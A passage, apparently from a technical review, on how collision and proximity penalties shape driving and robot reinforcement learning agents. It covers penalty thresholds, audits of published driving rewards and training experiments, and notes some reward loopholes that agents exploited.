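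Adding a proximity penalty makes the worst safe outcome worse, so P must be larger to keep a crash less attractive than that outcome. With w = 1, the lowest ordinary reward falls to −1, for a stationary car almost touching another, and P must exceed 2.05, equivalent to a single penalty of 20.5. Shorter time steps also raise the requirement. If the designer divides each second into ten steps and leaves γ at 0.9, H becomes 38 and P must exceed about 54, even without a proximity penalty.

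When w = 0, the formula requires a single penalty of 5.2, yet the close pass still beats following with C = 10. The formula assumes deterministic outcomes, so an unsafe action always ends in a violation. The close pass ends in one only 2 per cent of the time, which raises the necessary penalty to 83.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes. An action counts as unsafe if the chance of an eventual violation is at least p whatever the agent does next, and they assume that the violation happens within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula works only if q × γᴴ is greater than p. But they note that q cannot exceed p, and γᴴ is less than 1, so the condition as written cannot be met, whatever the penalty.

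The result has other limits. It covers only the violations on the designer's list, so it doesn't guarantee that a car will stop at stop signs if running them isn't listed. It describes the best policy, which a real agent may not find. To allow for errors in an agent's predictions, Thomas and colleagues proved a version in which the agent considers a set of possible next states and plans for the worst. In their experiments, they averaged over the predictions instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

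Those experiments used four simulated robots. A violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The method achieved returns similar to or better than those of safety methods that do not predict the future, with far fewer violations. When Thomas and colleagues set a fixed penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

### The Minmax penalty

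In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty that also works when outcomes are uncertain. There may then be no perfectly safe policy, so they call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state.

A chain of four states, in which every step costs 1, illustrates the problem. From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe state, and the other leads through an intermediate state to the goal. When actions always work, the unsafe route costs 1 and the safe route costs 2, so the agent chooses the unsafe one unless entering the unsafe state costs more than 2. When actions sometimes fail, the agent may be stuck in the intermediate state for several steps, so the penalty has to be larger to stop it from choosing the unsafe route.

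The Minmax penalty takes account of both delay and chance. It is the lower of r_min and

(r_min − r_max) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest average time to reach a final state, across all policies and starting points. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. It is 1 when outcomes are certain and approaches 0 as they become random. In the chain with reliable actions, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives −2, the same threshold worked out above.

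Nangue Tasse and colleagues define controllability as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. Two equally safe policies would make controllability zero and the penalty infinite, so the definition makes sense only for pairs that differ in safety. In the highway example, suppose the only options are following, which has no risk, and the close pass, which has a 2 per cent risk. Controllability is then 0.02. With a longest drive of ten steps and a reward per step between 0 and 1, the Minmax penalty is −500, about six times the penalty of 83 that the rewards in this example require. The formula gives a larger penalty because it has to work for any rewards within the same limits.

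Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if entering an unsafe state brings a reward below the Minmax penalty, every optimal policy is safe in their sense. When the safest route is also the quickest, the optimal policy takes it even without a penalty, so their further claim that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task, cannot be true in general.

Calculating the diameter and controllability would require knowing how every policy behaves, so their algorithm, ROSARL, estimates the penalty during training. It takes the lowest value the agent has estimated for any state, subtracts the highest, and uses the result as the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. This treats controllability as 1. If accidents keep happening, the lowest estimate falls and the penalty grows.

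They first tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without entering lava, and where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and −5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made the agent's movements more random, the estimated penalty was larger and the agent took longer, safer routes, though it still fell into the lava more often than before.

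A harder test used a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal among obstacles, in a version of OpenAI's Safety Gym where any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm, two algorithms that limit total violations, and the standard algorithm with the Minmax penalty. The first three earned high returns on short drives that often ended in collisions. The Minmax version collided far less often and still learned the task, but it earned lower returns. Because it differed from the standard algorithm only in the penalty, that comparison mainly confirms that −1 was too small. The comparison with the two violation-limiting algorithms is a stronger test, because they still collided often with their limit set at zero.

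Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that the method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a baby. The method also applies only to unsafe states that end the episode. A car that follows too closely for ten seconds without crashing never enters such a state, so designers cannot use the Minmax penalty to set the weight on closeness.

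### When the penalty makes the agent too cautious

An excessive collision penalty and an excessive proximity penalty have different effects. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any failure penalty above some threshold makes the best policy both safe and as good as a safe policy can be. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the value of states from which the agent can stay safe, because the best policy never incurs the penalty from those states. It may still change how quickly the agent learns.

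That reasoning holds only if there is a way of driving with no risk of collision. Suppose instead that following carries a risk of 0.1 per cent over ten seconds and the close pass still carries 2 per cent. With w = 0, following beats the pass once C exceeds about 88, but parking beats following once C exceeds about 8,300. The range of C in which following is best is wide because following is so much safer than passing.

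A proximity penalty has a narrower range because a car incurs it during ordinary driving. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much adding the penalty can reduce performance under the original reward. Suppose that the best policy under the original reward is in the danger zone for at most a fraction ε of the time, and the penalty there is at most λ per step. Under the new reward, that policy would score at most λ × ε per step lower. The best policy under the new reward must score at least as well, and removing the penalties from its score can only raise it. Measured by the original reward, the new policy therefore loses at most λ × ε per step.

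The same argument works for a graded penalty, with w in place of λ and average closeness in place of ε. On an open road where the best policy already keeps its distance, average closeness is zero, so the penalty does no harm and can only help learning. In dense traffic at 25 m/s, average closeness is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5w per step. At w = 1.67 the limit reaches 0.83, which is all the reward the car gets from driving. This is also the weight at which parking becomes the best policy.

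In the theorem, any lost return counts as damage, even when the designer wants the change in behaviour. The close pass has an average closeness of 0.2 over the ten seconds. At w = 0.73, where following starts to score higher than passing, the limit on lost return is 1.47 for the whole drive. Switching from passing to following loses exactly that much, but it makes the driving safer.

A penalty weight large enough to guarantee safety in the worst case may be too large for ordinary traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) replaced a penalty applied only on reaching an unsafe state with one applied at every step, in proportion to the predicted risk of reaching such a state. They assume that the risk rises steadily on the way to an accident, and calculate the weight above which every trajectory that ends in an accident has a lower return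 than any safe one of the same length. For an accident ten steps away, with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a predicted risk that starts at zero, the weight must exceed about 5.4. This figure counts only the penalties from the point where the risk passes 50 per cent.

With a weight of 5.4 on closeness, the car would park in dense traffic. The proof also assumes that safe trajectories incur no penalty, but on a busy road a closeness penalty applies even to safe driving. A penalty on predicted risk comes closer to meeting that assumption, because a good predictor would assign low risk to steady traffic, however dense.

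Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, adapt the formula from Thomas and colleagues to a reward that also depends on predicted risk. They calculate the margin between the worst return from a safe trajectory and the best return from an unsafe one. The designer chooses this margin, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on risk to match. Raising the margin from near zero shifts priority from performance to safety.

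Too much caution can also make an agent worse at avoiding accidents. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a car to recover from a skid without hitting anything. With a safety weight of 0.8, it succeeded in 81.8 per cent of tests. Raising the weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, and the paper suggests the policy had become too conservative while recovering.

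Another approach limits the average danger instead of fixing a weight in advance. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a driving agent with a "fear" signal, which combines the predicted risk of a violation with uncertainty about that prediction. Training maximises return while keeping average fear below a set level. They warn that too much fear makes driving overly conservative and too little exposes the agent to catastrophic failure.

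The same scheme would fail if it used closeness as the signal. Average closeness is 0.2 for the close pass and 0.5 for following in dense traffic, so a limit low enough to prevent the pass would also prevent the car from following in dense traffic.

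## Audits of published driving rewards

The highway reward in the previous sections is invented. Knox and colleagues did similar calculations for rewards that researchers had used to train driving agents. They gathered 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the authors for details the papers left out.

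### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues tested the rewards with eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault. Failing any of the other four is a warning that it may have one.

| Check | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
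| Preference order | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
| Risk tolerance | A collision rate at which driving still earns more than staying parked, although people would find it unacceptable |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that earn extra reward |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter but have no term, such as the passengers' experience |
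| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result, such as a collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that the designer adjusted until a particular agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an episode |

Only one of the ten papers gave all the details in the last row. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards used trial and error. Each started with a weighted sum, then changed the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

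A reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so it may learn behaviour that never appeared during tuning. They accept trial and error for shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, and when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

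### Rewarding the method instead of the result

The shaping check follows a standard textbook rule that a reward should reflect what the designer wants to happen, not how the designer thinks the agent should achieve it. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Four of the 13 penalised distance from the lane centre. Others penalised changing lanes or having the turn signal on. One penalised closeness to other vehicles, and another rewarded distance from them.

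Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

Jaritz and colleagues (2018) trained a car in a racing game with a reward for speed along the track, reduced according to the car's distance from the middle. Racing drivers use the full width of the track on bends. They reported that their car "will always try to remain in the track center", and gave this as one reason why its path was not optimal. One of the other rewards they tested subtracted nothing for position until the car passed the edge of the road.

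On a public road, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Reward terms for outcomes people care about can also conflict with safety. A fuel penalty, for example, discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues answer that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would be tiny beside the penalty for a crash, so the agent would still accelerate. However, an agent that gives up some safety to stay nearer the lane centre gains nothing that people want for its own sake.

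By this reasoning, a proximity penalty that stands in for the risk of a crash is shaping, because a close pass without contact does no damage. But Knox and colleagues also list passengers' experience among the results a driving reward should measure, and describe the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger. A close pass that frightens a passenger or a cyclist is a bad result in itself, so a designer could defend a proximity penalty as part of the true reward if its size matched the distress caused.

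### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They presumed that anyone responsible for the car would rather leave it parked. They could estimate both undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards; collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return.

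One of the seven rewards comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. The agent earns 1 for each metre of progress, so on a one-kilometre route it gets 0 for staying parked, 501 for crashing halfway and 1,003 for arriving. Knox and colleagues calculate that the penalty for wrecking the car is 0.00002, which equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The penalty for swerving fully into the other lane is 2. The main deterrent to crashing is that it ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward for the rest of the route. That loss is about 500 at the halfway point but only 10 when the car is ten metres from its destination.

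Another of the seven, from *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), rewards distance from the nearest vehicle. When no vehicle is within 20 metres, this term gives the car 7.5 per second. On an empty road, the car therefore receives 450 for a successful one-minute drive and 2,700 for staying parked until the six-minute time limit. However, the parked car also loses about 6,000 for standing still when its target speed is 60 km/h, which more than cancels the 2,700. Its total return is −3,711, compared with 175 for the crash.

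This result assumes that the target speed stays at 60 km/h, but in that system the agent sets its own target. If the agent lowered the target below about 21 km/h and stayed parked, it would earn more than by crashing. Below about 17 km/h, it would also earn more than by completing the route, so the car would do best by staying parked even though the reward would pass the check. The other six results are more robust because in each of them crashing returns at least 500 more than parking.

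### How much risk a reward accepts

The two remaining rewards put the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash would have to be before parking returned more than driving. They call the break-even probability the indifference point. If p is the probability of arriving safely, it satisfies

return when parked = p × return on arrival + (1 − p) × return after a crash

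The previous section used an equation of this kind to find the 17 per cent collision risk at which passing closely and following gave the same return.

One of the two rewards was for turning across a junction (Isele and colleagues, 2018). The agent loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful turn takes four seconds and covers 20 metres. The returns are:

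- crash halfway: 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 = −10.1
- parked until the 20-second limit: 100 steps × −0.01 = −1
- successful turn: 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 = 0.8

The equation is then −1 = 0.8p − 10.1 × (1 − p), which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. A car that crashes on 16.5 per cent of its turns, or about once for every five it completes, receives the same average reward as one that never sets off. Including the half-turn before the crash, the car covers 0.11 kilometres per collision.

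The other reward, from LeTS-Drive, breaks even at about one kilometre per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the risk for that age group by 37. A car at LeTS-Drive's break-even point would crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's, though one was for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road standards.

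The comparison is rough because Isele and colleagues' reward covers only a junction, one of the most dangerous parts of a journey, while the human figure averages over all kinds of road. If the car met one such junction per kilometre and never crashed anywhere else, the reward would break even at one collision every five to six kilometres, compared with one every 2,000 or so for the drunk teenager. To match the teenager under this more generous assumption, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 3,600.

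Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid arbitrary weights by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. They hadn't built such a reward, and they point out that some outcomes, such as breaking the law, are hard to price.

### Whether a heavy penalty stops the car from driving

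An agent crashes often at the start of training. If each crash carried a penalty of 3,600, the agent might correctly learn that its driving was not yet good enough to be worth the risk. It would then stay still and never get the practice it needed to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the agent improves, until it reflects real-world risk. The lower early penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the best policy at the end is the one that is best under the true reward. They propose this but leave the experiments to others.

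*CORAL* (2026) describes a driving agent with a similar schedule. Its designers change the weights over several training stages and phase in a large penalty for running red lights from the second stage. At each stage, they also increase the bonus for reaching the goal. A larger bonus makes a risky drive more worthwhile, so the collision penalty has to grow faster than the bonus for the agent to become more cautious.

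Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, kept the collision penalty small throughout. Their agent earns the percentage of the route it completes, reduced by factors for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1. They chose a penalty this small so that it would not deter the agent from starting to drive. Crashing halfway therefore returns up to 49, while parking returns 0, so the reward fails the preference check in Knox and colleagues' audit, which the paper cites.

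The trained agent nevertheless had far fewer collisions than Roach, an earlier planner whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading. On the same CARLA benchmark, its collision rate was 0.36 with vehicles and 0.01 with pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. An audit can establish how a reward ranks drives, but a trained agent's behaviour also depends on what it has learned. Arriving safely earns up to 100 under this reward, so an agent that can do so has no reason to crash. The low penalty matters when the agent cannot drive safely, or when it can make more progress by taking a risk.

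Those two agents differed in more than their rewards, since Jaeger and colleagues also trained theirs on about 30 times as much data as earlier work had used. They also compared the rewards more directly, using a driving score that combines route completion with deductions for infractions. With small training batches, the agent scored 34 under Roach's reward and 21 under theirs. With batches four times as large, it scored 2 under Roach's reward and 38 under theirs. Under Roach's reward, the agent got stuck standing still on many routes because a stationary car earned high reward for position and heading. Shaping terms therefore caused the problem that the objection attributes to heavy collision penalties.

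Roach's reward also had a loophole of the kind covered by Knox and colleagues' fourth check. A car received reward for standing still at a red light, so some agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red. Most eventually stopped, but the final agent still slowed down when approaching green lights. Knox and colleagues had found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error.

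In the nuPlan simulator, where each scene lasts 15 seconds, Jaeger and colleagues found that their original reward made agents aggressive, so they added a bonus for every step without a crash and reduced the weight on progress. A car that stays parked for the whole scene would now earn 60, one that crashes halfway 49.6, and one that completes the route 100. This version passes the preference check. Its indifference point is still very low, at p = 0.21, so even a car that crashes on 78 per cent of its drives earns more by driving than by parking. In practice, nuPlan starts each car at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so staying parked is seldom an option.

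### Rewards published since the audit

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating rewards apart from these eight checks, and considered it impractical to look for loopholes by hand in complex driving. Practice seems to have changed only partly, judging by a handful of rewards from 2025 and 2026, but these are too few to show how common each fault now is.

Jaeger and colleagues adopted the principle that a reward should specify what to do, not how to do it. They still kept a factor that falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, because the agent ignored lanes without it. In nuPlan they removed the penalty for the first half metre, since a car may need to move over for parked vehicles. They also kept a proximity term: if a one-second forecast shows the car touching another vehicle, the agent's reward for progress is halved for the next 50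 seconds in CARLA. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a more traditional reward, which subtracts a lane-centre penalty from rewards for speed and distance.

The preference check also exposes a problem in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). Its reward subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road. If a car can avoid hitting another vehicle only by swerving onto an empty verge, it is penalised less for the collision than for the swerve. A safety mechanism outside the reward could still prevent the car from choosing the collision.

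The October 2026 reward from Selim and colleagues passes the check over a single planning stretch, where a car that crashes earns less than one that stands still. But the reward for a perfect stretch is much larger than the penalty for a crash, so a car that drives one stretch perfectly and crashes in the next earns more than one that stands still throughout. Selim and colleagues also apply penalties during training that are not part of the reward, so checking the reward alone doesn't fully show what their planner learns.

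Reward design still involves trial and error, some of it now done by language models. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write shaped driving rewards because the true reward is sparse and hard to obtain directly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which compares such methods on robotics tasks, suggests that later rounds of revision mostly adjust the reward weights. In its tests on simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

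Other researchers have turned the preference check into a tool for designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, with the caveat that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model proposes rewards for a racing game, and the system trains agents only on those that agree best with stored preferences. The system can reject a bad reward without using computing time to train on it, but only if the stored comparisons include the kind of drive that the reward ranks wrongly.

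In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to replace trial and error altogether. The designer first asks why each objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and then chooses something measurable for each underlying aim. An algorithm removes redundant measurements. To set the weights, a person chooses between pairs of imaginary drives, and a second algorithm uses each choice to rule out some of the remaining possible weights.

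The choice of measurement can still reintroduce the problem the process is meant to remove. In their driving example, Shi and Knox measure collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A crash produces a high reading, but so does braking hard to avoid one. They recommend using several measurements together when an agent could exploit any single one.

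## Training experiments with proximity penalties

The most direct way to measure a proximity penalty's effect is to train the same agent with and without it and compare how the two versions drive. Few published experiments make this comparison cleanly. Researchers often change the network or its inputs along with the reward, and some report collisions but not how much distance the vehicle kept.

### Parking with one penalty removed

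Li and colleagues tested their parking agent in a simulator that reproduced scanned car parks. The agent's reward has a predictive collision term, which penalises planned paths that would hit something, and a soft collision term, which penalises moving closer to an obstacle. The team removed one term at a time. The table gives the results for ordinary parking spaces, with 200 attempts per version of the agent.

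| Version | Parked | Collided | Ran out of time | Left the permitted area | Gear changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.5% | 11.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 15.9 |
| No soft collision term | 73.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 13.7 |
| No predictive collision term | 77.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 16.6 |
| No anchor bonus | 76.5% | 20.0% | 3.5% | 0% | 12.3 |

Without the soft collision term, collisions rose from 23 to 33. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. If the rates stayed the same, each version would need about 380 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors. Successful attempts fell from 167 to 147, a more convincing difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

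These calculations omit variation between training runs, which can be large. When Jaeger and colleagues trained the Roach planner five times with its original settings, its driving score averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 14. Li and colleagues report a single number for each version of their reward.

The penalties don't seem to have made the car hesitate, since it ran out of time slightly less often with the full reward than with either collision term missing. It changed gear about two more times per attempt than the version without the soft term, which may mean that it made more small corrections to stay clear of obstacles. But removing the predictive term increased gear changes instead of reducing them. Li and colleagues do not report clearances, so it is unclear whether the car kept further from pillars throughout or only avoided the worst approaches.

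The last row of the table covers a bonus unrelated to obstacles, which the car receives once per attempt for reaching a position from which a simple rule-based planner could complete the manoeuvre. Removing it raised collisions to 20 per cent, more than removing either proximity term did. Li and colleagues chose this bonus over a continuous reward for the car's distance and angle to the space, because an agent can exploit that kind of reward by switching repeatedly between forward and reverse.

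Perception made a bigger difference than any part of the reward. During training, the driving network also learns to map obstacles and parking spaces from the camera images. When Li and colleagues removed these mapping tasks but kept both proximity penalties, the car collided in 71.5 per cent of attempts.

### Penalising predicted risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) tested a penalty on predicted risk. They trained agents in the MetaDrive simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in American cities, and tested them on 75 others. The standard version of one agent earned reward for speed and progress and lost it for jerky driving, collisions and leaving the road. A second version also lost reward for the risk to everyone involved, and a third for the risk to itself alone. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. It rises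 when the car's planned path overlaps with where another road user is likely to be.

| Version | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for everyone's risk | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Penalty for the car's own risk | 0.164 | 0.040 |

The penalty for everyone's risk reduced the risk to others by 60 per cent. The selfish penalty did almost as well, and Li and Okhrin suggest that a car taking a smoother, safer path for itself also creates fewer hazards for others. This may not hold for cyclists. In their harm formula, a car 20 times as heavy as a cyclist and bicycle undergoes only a twenty-first of the total change in speed in a collision, so the selfish penalty gives the car little incentive to stay clear. The two penalties may have similar average results because most encounters were with other cars.

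The experiment's main weakness is that it uses the same risk formula for the training penalty and the test. The test result therefore shows that the agent learned to lower the number it was penalised for. Li and Okhrin do not compare collision rates, average speeds or completed routes for these three versions, so the safer-looking ones may just have driven more slowly.

Li and Okhrin also counted the moments when the time to collision was under two seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. The standard agent had the most, while their main agent, EthicAR, had only three. EthicAR keeps total risk below a set limit instead of subtracting it from the reward. When they tightened the limit from 1.0 to 0.6, EthicAR's average risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.071. The limit worked less predictably in the selfish version, where the middle setting of 0.75 produced the highest risk, 0.157.

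In one test scene, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard agent steers slightly to one side, which makes the time to collision infinite because the car is no longer heading for the cyclist. It then tries to squeeze past. EthicAR stays behind for the whole scene. Li and Okhrin consider this the more responsible choice, and on that road it probably is. A test for excessive caution would need the same cyclist on an empty road, where a careful human driver would overtake.

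The skid-recovery experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to measuring excessive caution, since its designers changed only the safety weight.

### Moving away from one hazard towards another

A driver who brakes as hard as possible gets further from the vehicle ahead but closer to the one behind. Wang and colleagues compared this strategy with three others for the middle vehicle in a three-vehicle emergency stop. Hard braking caused the most harm of the four, measured using the vehicles' masses and the square of their speed difference at impact.

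In one set of tests, the front and rear vehicles travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The middle one travels at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². Because of communication delays, the middle vehicle starts braking after 0.5 seconds and the rear one after 0.8.

Suppose both gaps are 10 metres. If the middle vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it stops in 32 metres. The rear vehicle needs 49 metres but has only 42, so it hits the middle one with a speed difference of nearly 6 m/s. If the middle vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² instead, all three stop about 2 metres apart. A penalty for closeness to the vehicle ahead would favour the harder braking, which causes the collision.

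Wang and colleagues trained agents on their two-sided reward with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. Both agents caused less harm on average than braking at the best constant rate did. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the closeness terms, because the agents could also vary their braking from moment to moment.

The two agents also handled the same conflict differently. In one scenario, the vehicle in front was 5 metres ahead and initially 4 m/s faster, and another vehicle was 9 metres behind. The PPO agent sped up briefly before braking, which left more room behind it. The SAC agent slowed down for most of the scenario and kept more room in front. Their rewards and weights were identical, so a designer could not have predicted from the reward alone which neighbour the vehicle would move towards.

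### Robots among pedestrians

Reward functions for robots that share pavements with people often include a discomfort distance. A robot loses reward whenever it is closer to someone than this, even if it touches nobody. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) sets the distance at 10 centimetres for adults and 20 for children and cyclists. The penalty is mild, since a robot 10 centimetres from a child loses 0.1 per second, compared with 2.5 for hitting the child. The robot earns 0.3 for each checkpoint and at least 3 for reaching its destination.

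The researchers tested several methods on 1,000 simulated journeys, using street maps of a large European city. Each robot had to avoid buildings and a changing group of 12 adults, children and cyclists. SARL is an older method that does not distinguish between types of road user. EB-CADRL, the researchers' own earlier method, distinguishes between them in both its penalties and its network inputs. HMP-DRL adds a planned route with checkpoints. Every journey ends in an arrival, a collision or a timeout, so the timeout figures below are what remains after subtracting arrivals and collisions.

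| Method | Arrived | Collided | Timed out | Average time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 52.4% | 28.9% | 18.7% | 78 s |
| EB-CADRL | 64.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% | 93 s |
| HMP-DRL without checkpoint reward | 61.5% | 13.0% | 25.5% | 80 s |
| HMP-DRL | 83.6% | 12.3% | 4.1% | 72 s |

EB-CADRL had fewer than half as many collisions as SARL, but it took 15 seconds longer on average to arrive and timed out slightly more often. Greater caution could explain the longer times and extra timeouts. However, the two methods differ in more than their penalties, and EB-CADRL's average time may include harder journeys that SARL never completed.

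EB-CADRL and SARL differed only slightly in the distances they kept from people. During encounters closer than 30 centimetres, EB-CADRL stayed an average of 18 centimetres from children, compared with 15 for SARL. It went slightly closer to adults, averaging 14.7 centimetres compared with 15.4 for SARL. This fits EB-CADRL's milder penalty for adults, but a difference of less than a centimetre may not be meaningful.

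Robots that move among people can freeze because every available path brings them too close to someone, or take long detours around a crowd. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky do not count either behaviour separately, but both could lead to timeouts. The last two rows of the table suggest that most timeouts had another cause. The robots in those rows had the same discomfort penalty, and adding the checkpoint reward cut timeouts from 25.5 per cent to 4.1 per cent while collisions barely changed.

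In a second test, with only three people or cyclists around the robot, EB-CADRL timed out on 25.4 per cent of journeys, about as often as with the larger group. Timeouts should have fallen if crowds had been the main obstacle, so this result also suggests that the robot, which had no planned route, got stuck behind buildings.

This reward has no discomfort penalty for fixed obstacles, so the robot can pass very close to a wall without losing reward. Fixed obstacles accounted for 46 per cent of HMP-DRL's collisions. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky mention that a designer could add a penalty for closeness to walls, but their comparisons do not include one.

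### Training without a distance penalty

Highway-env's designers expect collision penalties alone to teach a car to keep its distance. Self-play experiments test a similar idea on a much larger scale. Many copies of the same policy share a simulated road, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Gigaflow, a self-play system that Apple researchers published in 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road).

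In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents in the same way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward, modelled on Gigaflow's, has no term for distance from other vehicles. A car receives 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and smaller amounts for staying near the lane centre and facing the right way. At its highest weight, the penalty for hitting another vehicle is 1 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so a collision at 20 m/s cancels the reward for 12 waypoints.

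During training, each car drew its reward weights at random. Some cars therefore put avoiding collisions above almost everything else while others largely ignored them, and the policy had to learn to drive among both. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set the collision weight to its maximum.

They then tested the policy on three sets of routes in CARLA, running each route three times. Their better agent had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. Its vehicle collision rates on the three sets were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, compared with 0.07, 0.00 and 0.08 for Gigaflow. These results largely support highway-env's prediction, since the agent learned to avoid most collisions without a proximity penalty.

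A proximity penalty might still help with some of the remaining collisions. Five of the 15 were sideswipes, and three happened in the oncoming lane while the car was passing another vehicle. A penalty for sideways closeness would have discouraged some of these manoeuvres, but testing whether it would have prevented the collisions would require training a second version of the agent with that penalty.

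On CARLA's overall driving score, the agent earned between 17 and 29 out of 100 on the three sets, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Many of the lost points were for traffic violations. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that in 16 per cent of them the car had used the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The line covered only the car's own lane, so driving around it avoided the penalty.

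The agent also became stuck in 17 per cent of the test scenarios, although it had no distance penalty to make it cautious. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards it. Both braked in time, but then neither gave way. At other times it stopped partway through a tight turn although it had enough room to continue, perhaps because it had not trained on such turns.

CaRL, the agent that Jaeger and colleagues trained with a simple reward, tests the same idea less directly because its reward includes a proximity term. Much of its success came from more training. When they increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps and used larger batches, the driving score rose from 31 to 64 and route completion rose from 63 to 82 per cent.

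CaRL still drove less safely than PDM-Lite, the best hand-written planner in the same test. PDM-Lite scored 73, and its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.18, half of CaRL's. But PDM-Lite had an advantage, because it receives information from the benchmark about which dangerous situation is coming and has special rules for some of them.

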